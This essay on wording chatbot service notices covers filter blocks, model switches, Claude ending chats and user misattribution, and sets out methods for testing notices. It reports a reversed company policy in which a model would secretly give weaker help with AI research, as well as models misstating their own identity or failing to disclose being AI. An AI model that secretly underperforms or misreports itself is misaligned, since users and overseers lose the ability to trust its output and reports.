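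Experience also affects how users interpret errors. According to *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro found that people with a computing background or a lot of practice treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on, while novices thought the model had done it of its own accord and found it uncanny.

Source misattribution also occurs on social media. In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that more than half did not know an algorithm chose which posts they saw. Participants often assumed that friends whose posts were missing had decided to exclude them, so they drew conclusions about their friendships from the output of a ranking program. Researchers use the term "folk theory" for the informal explanation people build of a system they can't inspect.

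Once users know that hidden rules exist, they may start to see them everywhere. Social media users suspect platforms of "shadowbanning" them, which means hiding their posts without telling them, and chatbot users now have a similar suspicion about models. In the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, one user claims that OpenAI swaps in weaker models "silently on the server side". The user's evidence is that the same task gives different results through a subscription and through paid developer access. Replies vary from one run to the next anyway, so this doesn't establish a swap, but users can't rule one out.

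### Showing the joins

Designers usually try to make a product seamless, so that its parts feel like one thing. *Undoing Seamlessness* (2022) contrasts this with seamful design, which deliberately reveals some of the product's complexity. The idea goes back to computer scientist Mark Weiser, who wanted systems with "beautiful seams". *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) gives the example of Wi-Fi, where people who can't see where the coverage is weak may reasonably expect it to be perfect. For notices in a chatbot, the most important seams are between the model and the filter, and between one model and another.

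*PatchLens* (2026) cites Inman and Ribes's argument that no system reveals all of itself, so designers using seamful design have to choose which boundaries to expose. For a service notice, a sensible choice is the boundary where the failure occurred. A notice about a dropped Wi-Fi connection, for example, doesn't need to explain classifiers.

The evidence that such explanations help is mixed. *Explainable AI Reloaded* describes a study in which 43 AI users helped with the design and researchers identified three benefits of the approach. This suggests people can work with seams, but it doesn't show that seeing one corrects a false belief. Eslami's team came closer to testing that. They showed participants what Facebook's algorithm had left out, using a tool that *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (2020) cites as an example of the seamful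 approach. Participants who had not known about the algorithm were surprised and angry at first. Months later, most participants were about as satisfied with Facebook as before and felt more in control of it.

Explaining why content was blocked can also change users' behavior. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analyzed 32 million Reddit posts and found that people who received a reason for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Reasons from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which suggests that automatic notices can work too. But the study was observational, and communities that explain their decisions may differ in other ways.

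Other research is less favorable to explaining the system. Seymour and colleagues cite a study in which people completed more tasks after learning how other users had succeeded than after learning how the system worked. Neither kind of explanation improved their understanding of the system as a whole much. Seymour and colleagues also cite evidence that even wrong explanations raise trust, so a notice that gives a plausible but false cause could do more damage than one that gives no cause. *Sensible AI* (2022) favors revealing complexity because doing so discourages people from accepting results without thought, but it warns against overloading them.

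The practical answer is to explain in layers. The notice itself names the part that acted and the next step. A link labeled "Why did this happen?" opens a few more sentences, such as these for the parent who asked about cleaning products:

"This app uses a separate program to check replies, and that program stopped this one. The model that writes the replies did not make the decision. No person was reading the chat."

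The last sentence belongs there only if it is true. A full account of routers, classifiers and tools can go on a linked help page for the few people who want it. People seem to want explanations mainly for difficult or important tasks, according to research that Seymour and colleagues review, so the link should be easy to ignore.

### A different model in the same window

A change of model is harder to explain than a block because nothing visibly breaks. OpenAI announced on September 2, 2025, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which take longer to work through a request. Later that month, many paying users were angry that ChatGPT was moving them off the model they had picked, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Nick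 Turley promised that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

Disclosing a model switch only when asked is weak disclosure, because a user has to suspect a switch before asking about one. The answer may also be wrong. A user posting as ihssmaheel on a Google developer forum reported this error in *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*. A reply explained that models often guess their own name unless their instructions contain it. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that models were inconsistent even in disclosing that they were AI, and that text models did so less than 1.5% of the time when explicitly instructed to hide it. The app should therefore provide the model's name.

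ChatGPT did have such a label. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes* reported that the model's name appeared when users hovered over the "Regenerate" button, which few people would do by accident. In the forum post *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user described seeing a line that named GPT-5 while the menu still showed GPT-4o. If that is accurate, the app displayed both the user's choice and the actual model without explaining the difference. A line such as "You chose GPT-4o. GPT-5 answered this message" would have explained it.

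Protests over GPT-4o give some idea of how much users want a company to account for its decisions. OpenAI removed the model in August 2025, restored it after complaints and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o. Among the 27,560 that made a specific demand, 46% called for the company to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% asked for access to the model. About 21% opposed changes to its behavior, including routing. These figures describe committed protesters, who posted from only 6,270 accounts. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has not finished checking the results.

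The protesters were often attached to the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found signs of attachment in about 27% of 1,482 posts from the first days, and signs of dependence for work or other tasks in about 13%. It also quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

Users can notice a real change but describe it wrongly. Many called GPT-4o's successors cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested several model generations and found that their handling of safety had changed while their empathy had not. A company that knows what it changed can tell users, who otherwise have to infer it from the tone of a reply.

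Sensitive conversations need less explanation on screen. A grieving person who read "We switched models because you seem distressed" would learn that a program had assessed them. A small, permanent label with the model's name is enough at that moment. The reason can go behind a link: "ChatGPT uses this model for some personal topics. The switch is automatic."

### The partner who changed

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion. Roughly half of its users regarded theirs as a romantic partner, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). In 2023 the company removed erotic role-play for everyone. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats the removal as a natural experiment and attributes the distress that followed to "identity discontinuity", the feeling that the companion was no longer the same individual.

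*Alignment Is Not Enough* cites a Harvard working paper in which the share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%. More than 99% of posts were still about something else, and the figures don't measure how many people became unwell.

Some users felt "sexually rejected", as if the companion had lost interest in them. Others wrote that it had been "lobotomized", which puts the blame on whoever altered it. *AI Gossip* (2025) reports that people felt betrayed by both the companion and the company. Only the company had made a decision, and it later restored some of the features for paying users.

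A notice in the company's name might have spared people the sense of rejection: "From today, no Replika companion can take part in erotic role-play. We made this change for all users, and nothing you wrote caused it." Nobody has tested such a notice, and it would not have brought back the partners people had lost. Much of the grief was probably about that loss.

### What products disclose in late 2026

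Anthropic now gives users some control over model switches, as well as notice of them. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that users of Fable 5 and 5.1 can turn automatic switching off. A flagged message then pauses the chat, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model. If automatic switching is on, the model menu stays on the new model after a switch, so it matches the label on the reply.

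The notice, or text one click away from it, should also cover repeat switches and charges. A user who goes back to Fable may trigger another switch, because the original request is still in the conversation. Without a warning, the second switch looks like stubbornness to the user. Anthropic also charges for some requests that its filters stop before any text appears, including certain biology requests. The notice should tell users who pay by use when they have been charged for a blocked message.

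Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* describes an earlier arrangement in which users could continue a filtered chat with Claude Sonnet 4, rephrase the message or send feedback. Offering another model makes it fairly clear that the first is a replaceable component. It can also confuse people, because a request that is too dangerous for one model seems acceptable for another. The notice can clear this up by explaining that the more capable model has the stricter filter.

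OpenAI's wording has improved. One of its current notices reads "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time" and offers a faster model that may be less capable. This describes a step in the process and what the user would give up by skipping it. OpenAI warns that some models or app versions still use older lines, such as "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", which implies that the user is under suspicion.

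Users have sometimes been told about switching only after it happened. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, what appears to be an OpenAI statement promises that every version of Codex, its coding tool, will tell people when a security check has rerouted them. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések* (2026), describe pauses for GPT-6 Astra that let the user "review and decide how to proceed".

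Support staff need to use the same vocabulary as the notices, because later explanations can obscure what a good notice made clear. In a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, *We are unable to complete this request because it was blocked*, the notice correctly named Anthropic's usage policy. A helpful reply attributed the block to Anthropic's safety systems, but then described a similar case in which someone's game involved explosions and "the model didn't like that".

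### The people who wrote the filter

A serious objection to non-agentic wording is that a notice such as "An automatic filter stopped this reply" can make a company's decision sound like an accident. People chose what the filter looks for, how cautious it is and whether anyone can appeal. When DeepSeek's app removed answers about Tiananmen Square, a notice about an automatic filter would have been accurate but would also have helped to hide censorship.

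The objection is right about notices that leave out the company, but it doesn't justify going back to "I can't discuss this", which hides the company even more. Non-agentic wording only avoids presenting the event as the model's intention. The notice can still name the people responsible, as in "Our filter stopped this reply under our rules on dangerous chemicals." If the app and the rule belong to different companies, the notice should name the rule's owner, as the Cursor notice did.

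When a company's rule causes a block, the app should show the user the company's name, the general subject of the rule if the app has it, and a way to object, because people can't disagree with a rule they don't know exists. On a small screen, the word "Filter" alone is acceptable if the next tap shows who wrote the rule.

An accident involves no rule to defend or appeal against, so the message should state the cause plainly and, if the company's equipment failed, include an apology. But some apparent accidents are partly the result of a decision. For example, a company may serve paying customers first when its servers are busy. If a free user sees only "The service has too many requests", the message has left out that decision. "The service is busy, and we are serving paying users first" is less pleasant to read, but it explains why the chatbot still works for a friend who pays.

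A mistaken filter block results partly from a rule and partly from an accident. In the "David Mayer" case, OpenAI said a tool had flagged the name by mistake. "Glitch" would be the wrong word for this because it would hide the list of names, and "policy" would defend a block the company did not want. After a review, the company can honestly say, "Our filter stopped this message by mistake, and we have corrected it."

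In a model refusal, the model's output determined the result, whether or not the model has anything like a will. It normally needs no service notice because the refusal is already on the screen. The company still shares responsibility because it trained the model, but a notice blaming a filter would be false. The reasons given in a refusal can make its source unclear. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that models justified refusals by citing content policy, legal risk or the length of the text, and considered some of these reasons dubious. Length accounted for 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals but only 5.2% of GPT-5's. Because a model can also cite "content policy", users can't tell from that phrase whether a filter or the model acted, so the label has to show which it was.

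### When Claude ends the chat

When the model itself ends a conversation, the notice should name the model. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to do this in its chat apps, for rare cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the feature came mainly from research on the possible welfare of AI systems. The company is "highly uncertain" whether Claude has moral status, meaning interests that matter for their own sake, and considers the feature an easy precaution.

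"Claude ended this chat" is accurate here because the model's output ended it, so "An automatic filter ended this chat" would be wrong. "Claude felt hurt and left" and the friendlier "Claude has had enough" both add a feeling that nobody has established. The notice should also mention Anthropic's part, because Claude can end a chat only where the company allows it: "Claude ended this chat using a feature that Anthropic provides for persistent abuse. You can start a new one."

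That wording accuses the user of abuse, and the accusation may be wrong. Claude might misjudge a novelist working on a violent scene. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that Claude may also end a chat because the user asked it to, and then the mention of abuse would be false and insulting. The safest default is to leave out the reason and link to a page about the feature. The Decoder's reporter tried to provoke Claude into ending a conversation and failed, which fits Anthropic's description of the feature as a last resort.

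Claude's ability to end a chat makes every other notice more important. Before this feature existed, users who thought the chatbot had hung up on them were always mistaken, but now that it occasionally does, a user whose chat stops because of a server fault has more reason to suspect the model ended it. An app should show "Claude ended this chat" only when the model took that action, and should give that notice its own cause code and icon.

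Mistaking a technical failure for Claude's decision to end a conversation is most harmful to a person in crisis. *Claude Models Can Now End Conversations in Extreme Cases, Says Anthropic* reports that Claude does not end conversations when there are signs of self-harm or urgent danger, so if one stops, something else almost certainly caused it. The notice should list crisis numbers first and then name the cause, so that the person doesn't think Claude chose to leave.

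### What a company can keep secret

Companies have a reason to disclose less than users want, because someone who learns exactly why a filter acted can use that knowledge to get around it. In June 2026 Anthropic tried an extreme form of secrecy, in which users would see no sign that the model was limiting its help. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the new model's 319-page safety document disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with building advanced AI models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

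Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic reversed the policy the next day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement. In it, Anthropic argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust, because people can probe it, and that takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and affect fewer innocent users. The company nevertheless called its choice "the wrong tradeoff".

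The main drawback of a hidden limit, as the developer Ready (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, is that a user who gets a bad answer can no longer tell whether the limit or an ordinary mistake caused it. If 5% of answers were poor for ordinary reasons (an invented figure), a million requests would produce about 50,000 accidentally poor answers and 300 deliberately weakened ones. The hidden limit would explain fewer than one poor answer in 100, yet anyone working on AI could reasonably suspect it in every case. A secret limit therefore encourages folk theories, some of which will be correct.

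A company can tell users that a filter acted without revealing how it works. The notice can include the general subject of the rule and the user's options but leave out the score, the threshold and the matched phrase. If even the subject would help an attacker, the notice can reasonably link to the full usage policy instead. Such notices still give a determined attacker some information with each attempt, so the filter has to withstand repeated attempts and the company may need to limit them.

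### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. It does not require companies to tell people which component produced a particular line.

The EU's Digital Services Act is more demanding, but it was written with other services in mind. A hosting service, which stores material for its users, must give specific reasons when it removes a user's content or suspends an account for breaking the rules. It must also say whether the decision was automated and how to challenge it. All but the smallest online platforms must also handle complaints without relying on automation alone. How far these duties apply to chatbots is unsettled. They would fit a closed account or a deleted chat better than a reply that a filter stopped halfway, because the user did not provide the reply.

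European data protection law gives people the right to have a human review a fully automated decision and to contest it, but only if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Losing an account that holds years of work might qualify, but having a question about bleach blocked would not.

No general US federal law entitles users to a reason or an appeal when a chatbot's filter blocks them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that knowingly blamed "high demand" for its filter blocks would risk such action.

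State laws on companion chatbots focus on disclosure and crises. California's law, passed in 2025, requires a clear notice that the companion is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts that refers users to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. New York requires a similar procedure for suicidal thoughts, and reminders for users of all ages in long conversations. As passed, neither law gives users a right to know why a filter stopped a reply or to appeal the decision.

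Reminders that the user is talking to an AI are also service notices, and they appear on a timer regardless of what the user has just typed. One will eventually appear right after "I love you" or "Are you real?", where "You are talking to an AI" would look like a cold answer. Adding "This reminder appears every three hours" shows that a timer triggered it.

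## Testing whether users attribute a message correctly

Much of the advice on wording and placement is inferred from research on robots, gadgets and model refusals. A company can check that advice on its own product by showing people a notice and asking where the notice came from.

### The attribution table

Suppose researchers show each of five events to 100 people and ask them what caused the message. "Company rule" means a fixed limit unrelated to content, such as a cap on messages per day. The numbers are invented.

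| True source | Model | Classifier | Company rule | Outage | Own connection | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | **70** | 10 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Classifier | 30 | **45** | 15 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Company rule | 12 | 6 | **70** | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Outage | 6 | 2 | 2 | **72** | 10 | 8 |
| Own connection | 8 | 1 | 1 | 25 | **58** | 7 |

The source misattribution rate is the number of answers that name a wrong source, divided by all answers. With 315 correct answers and 35 "don't know" answers out of 500, the remaining 150 are wrong, so the rate is 30%. People who say they don't know hold no false belief about the source, so they don't count as wrong. Researchers should still report how many there are, because a notice so vague that everyone answered "don't know" would have a misattribution rate of 0%.

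The individual cells matter more than the overall rate. Users blamed the model for 56 of the 400 service notices (14%), but for 30 of the 100 filter blocks, so the filter notice needs work first. The top row is a check for overcorrection. If a new design led people to blame a filter for everything, the classifier row would improve, but users would also mistake the model's own refusals for filter blocks.

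The team has to decide how to score some cells before the test begins. Someone who blames a company rule for a filter block is partly right, since a filter applies the company's rules. Counting those 15 answers as correct lowers the overall rate to 27%, and a team that makes this decision after seeing the results can pick whichever figure it prefers.

A possible pass mark comes from safety signs. The *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991) cites a draft American standard under which at least 85% of people should understand a symbol and no more than 5% should make a "critical confusion". For a service notice, critical confusions might include believing that a person has read the chat, that help is on its way, or that the message has a hidden meaning for the reader. According to the protocol, symbols for unfamiliar hazards such as lasers may never reach 85%. Filter notices could also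 fall short, because many users have never heard of a filter.

### What to ask and what to count

Well-established questionnaires about mind measure how far people see things as having minds or humanlike qualities, not whether they attribute a message to the right source. In the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), people rate from 0 to 10 how far various things have intentions, emotions or free will. One item in the version that *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reproduces is "To what extent does the average computer have a mind of its own?" The Godspeed questionnaire, which comes from robot research, asks about one particular system, such as whether it seems lifelike or conscious. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) used the IDAQ to measure participants' general tendency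 to anthropomorphize and Godspeed to measure their impressions of the study's chatbot.

Fairly small influences can change how people answer questions about a chatbot's mind. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people credited language models with more mental capacities after seeing them presented as companions, and replicated the result with new participants nine months later. But someone can find a chatbot very lifelike and still know that a filter stopped its reply. The IDAQ is most useful for checking whether a notice also works for people who readily attribute minds to nonhuman things.

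An open question such as "What just happened?" tests attribution more directly. It should come before any list of answers, because people who see "a safety filter" on a list learn that filters exist. In the sign protocol, people write down both what a symbol means and what they should do about it, and they are shown "be careful" as an example of an answer too vague to score. "It stopped working" is also too vague, so the interviewer needs to ask, "What made it stop?" The list should use words that users already use. In Reddit posts that *Technically Love* (2026) collected, people with AI companions blamed "the filter", model updates or censorship.

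Coders also have to allow for figures of speech, such as "it cares", an example in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026).

Comprehension checks test who or what users think produced a message by asking what they would expect as a result. Researchers can ask participants whether their prompt would work if they sent it again, whether another model might answer it, and whether a person was reading. The answers help identify participants who copy "an automatic filter" from the notice without knowing what it means. They can't show what participants would have thought if nobody had asked.

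Logs of what users type next avoid that problem, but they are hard to interpret. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), about 27% of user messages in WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, were new attempts at an earlier request with feedback added, and another 5% were new attempts without feedback. A user who tries again after a notice may therefore be doing nothing unusual. A user who leaves may have gotten what they wanted or given up, as *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* points out.

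*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for labeling each message in a log by whether the user treats the assistant as having a mind. In conversations between two language models, about 34% of the simulated user's messages did so, often just by asking "What do you think?" A log study of notices should therefore compare interrupted chats with uninterrupted ones and also count more telling reactions, such as apologizing, asking "Why did you delete that?" or dropping a reasonable question.

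### The nearest experiment so far

A limited search in December 2026 found no study from 2025 or 2026 that varied the service notices in a language-model product and measured whether people saw an intention behind them. In the closest experiment, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) varied the delay before a chatbot's replies. 240 American adults did writing or advice tasks with the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, and were randomly assigned to wait about 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every reply.

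The researchers' software held each reply back until a set time had passed. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 (about 31%) attributed it to the AI thinking or processing, while about 14% suspected a technical problem such as a poor connection. People rated the replies as more thoughtful after 20 seconds than after 2 (6.11 against 5.76 on a seven-point scale), although the same model had produced them.

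The delay made no detectable difference to how many prompts participants sent or how much text they copied, so a company that looked only at its logs would have missed the effect.

The 31% is a rough figure. The question asked how the delay had influenced participants' judgment of the replies and gave thoughtfulness as an example, which may have suggested the idea of thinking to them. It did not ask what caused the delay, so people who gave no cause may still have had one in mind. The two coders agreed only moderately on some themes (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and well on others (0.80). The study also tested a pause rather than a notice, and nothing on the screen gave an explanation, true or false.

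Other experiments varied the wording but measured something other than attribution. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared apologies for the model's own mistakes. In *As a Large Language Model*, 800 people judged an exchange in which ChatGPT either did or did not mention being a machine. The mention affected their judgments only weakly, and the effect depended on the topic.

In two experiments reported in *Artificial Normality* (Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026), small errors seemed more normal when a chatbot seemed more human, and users were then less inclined to look for a cause. This seems to conflict with the idea that an error makes people look for a mind, though a minor slip in a conversation is much less significant than a vanished answer. It also complicates testing, because some participants will have no theory about a notice until a researcher asks for one. The possible answers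 should therefore include "I didn't think about it."

### Comparing two wordings

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Participants could write shopping advice about household cleaners in a test app with a real filter that stops any reply containing the word "bleach". When the filter acts, the app picks one of two notices at random:

- "I can't help with that right now."
- "An automatic filter stopped this reply. You can edit your message or try another model."

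Everything else stays the same, including the position of the notice and the amount of text the user loses. The second notice is true because the filter is real. Participants then say what happened, and coders sort the answers without being told who saw which notice, although answers that repeat the words "automatic filter" may reveal it. The two notices differ in several ways, so a better result for the second would show that the notice works as a whole, but not that dropping "I" made the difference. Testing the pronoun alone would take another pair of notices that differ only in that word.

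The team also has to decide how many people it needs. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the usual formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the misattribution rates the team expects with the old and new notices. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% threshold, which means that if the notices were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 20% to 10%:

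n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01 = 7.84 × 25 = 196

The test needs about 196 people per group, or 392 in all. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives about 199 per group. If 10% of participants are likely to drop out, the team should recruit 196 ÷ 0.9, or 218, per group. Smaller improvements take many more people to detect. Halving the effect, to a fall from 20% to 15%, more than quadruples the number needed, to about 902 per group.

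### The case that the test misses

Suppose one person in 10,000 takes a notice as a secret message and acts on it. A test with 392 participants has about a 4% chance of including at least one such person. If none of the 196 people shown the new notice reacts that way, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15,000 people per million.

Researchers would need about 30,000 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such reaction. By the same formula, they would need about 470,000 in each group to show that a new wording halves the rate from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. A large chatbot has that many users, but its logs don't record what they believe, and the belief may take weeks to form. Paid volunteers who know they are in a half-hour study are also unlikely to resemble someone who has been talking to a chatbot for 16 hours a day.

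A change in wording can improve the average result while making rare misreadings worse. "An automatic filter stopped this reply" might halve the number of people who blame the model but also convince a few frightened users that someone is monitoring them. A test of 392 people would show only the improvement.

### Studying people who are prone to unusual beliefs

One way to deal with the numbers is to recruit people who are more likely to see hidden messages. Researchers could screen for them with the short version of the Peters Delusions Inventory, a set of 21 yes-or-no questions used with the general public. One question asks whether things in magazines or on TV ever seem to have been "written especially for you", which is close to an idea of reference. For every "yes", people also rate how distressing the idea is, how much they think about it and how convinced they are, as *Experimental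 Sleep Deprivation Results in Diminished Perceptual Stability Independently of Psychosis Proneness* describes. A high score indicates a tendency toward such ideas and does not mean that the person is ill.

Careless answers are a serious problem in online recruitment. Someone who clicks at random will say "yes" to about ten of the 21 questions and may look highly prone to delusions. They will also answer the questions about the notice at random, which creates a false link between unusual beliefs and misattribution. *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health* describes this effect in other symptom questionnaires, where careless respondents scored higher for anxiety, depression and mania. The issue is still disputed. *Disentangling biases in responding from substantive effects in computational psychiatry* (Gillan, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) responds to a warning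 that inattention and a habit of saying "yes" can inflate such correlations. Attention checks help, and researchers should report results with and without the people who fail them.

Even attentive participants who score high on delusion-proneness differ from other people in more than one way. *Delusion-proneness displays comorbidity with traits of autistic-spectrum disorders and ADHD* links delusion-proneness to traits of autism and ADHD. A participant may also misjudge a notice because they skimmed it.

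In *Corollary Discharge Failure in an Oculomotor Task Is Related to Delusional Ideation*, participants filled in the questionnaire online and anonymously after the laboratory tasks, partly to encourage spontaneous answers. A study that recruits by score needs the answers beforehand, but asking about messages on TV just before showing a strange message could influence how participants interpret it. Giving the questionnaire several weeks earlier, along with others, reduces this risk.

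Ordinary chatbot experiments already have some useful safeguards. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warned participants that they might see bad content, filtered the replies, put a "Report Content" button on each one, and let people stop at any time and keep the pay they had earned.

These participants need more protection than that, above all from deception. If researchers secretly stage an error, a participant who suspects that it was arranged is right, and the debriefing confirms it. It is safer to tell participants at the start that the app contains a filter and will show notices, even though this makes the test less realistic. Researchers could also show a screenshot of someone else's interrupted chat and ask what that person should conclude. The tasks should avoid grief, religion, surveillance and anything else that may already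 worry the participant.

A clinician should help decide who is too unwell to take part, be available during sessions and have the authority to stop the study. The team should contact participants again a few days later, since a belief may grow after the session. Research with people who have had psychosis could sensibly start with interviews about notices they have already seen, with the agreement of those treating them. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) is a partial template. Its 22 participants used a chatbot for a month, and interviewers then explained step by step how it worked. Explaining gradually would show which fact changes someone's mind, but the chatbot in that study had conversational motives that participants didn't know about at first, and concealing such motives would be a bad idea here.

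### Simulated users

Researchers can avoid these risks by having a language model play the vulnerable user. Yan and colleagues simulated their users partly because they could not ethically pair a distressed person with an assistant told to flatter and not to suggest outside help.

Their results show that simulated users are a weak substitute for real ones. When they described the user as anxious about attachment, the share of messages that treated the assistant as having a mind rose by 24 percentage points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user, but by only 1.6 when GPT-6.1 Sol did. The choice of model mattered more than most of the traits. They also cite a study in which changes to the AI affected real people much more than simulated ones. A simulation could therefore show no difference between two notices that people would react to very differently.

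Comparisons with humans also cast doubt on simulated users. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found hints of bias and a lack of depth in GPT-4o's imitation of 30 participants. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited real users in four countries, calls simulated users "unreliable proxies" in its full title.

Simulating users with delusions is also circular, because a model instructed to play someone who sees hidden messages will report one in any notice. Simulated users are still useful for checking that each failure triggers the right notice and that coders can apply their categories.

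### Reports from real use

Incident reports can pick up severe cases that no experiment of practical size would include. A notice could have a "Report a problem with this message" link for the user and for relatives or clinicians who have the reference number. Each report would need to include the exact text on the screen, the cause code and a sentence on what the person thought had happened. Such a record might have settled what Eugene Torres saw before his message "magically deleted".

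Complaints are much less useful without a code for their cause. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) sorted failures reported by users of AI companions, and 2,868 records concerned language and inappropriate behavior. These included delayed reactions and incomplete sentences, either of which could come from the model, a filter, a length limit or a bad connection, so the company has to get the cause from its own logs.

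Reports also need to be compared with how often the app displayed each notice. If an old notice leads to 40 worrying reports in 10 million displays and a new one leads to 10 in 2 million, the new notice has the higher rate, at 5 reports per million compared with 4. Both rates are underestimates, since many people never report anything, and someone who thinks the company is sending secret messages is unlikely to write to its support team. A sudden rise in the rate after a change of wording is still a good reason to go back to the old notice while staff read the reports.
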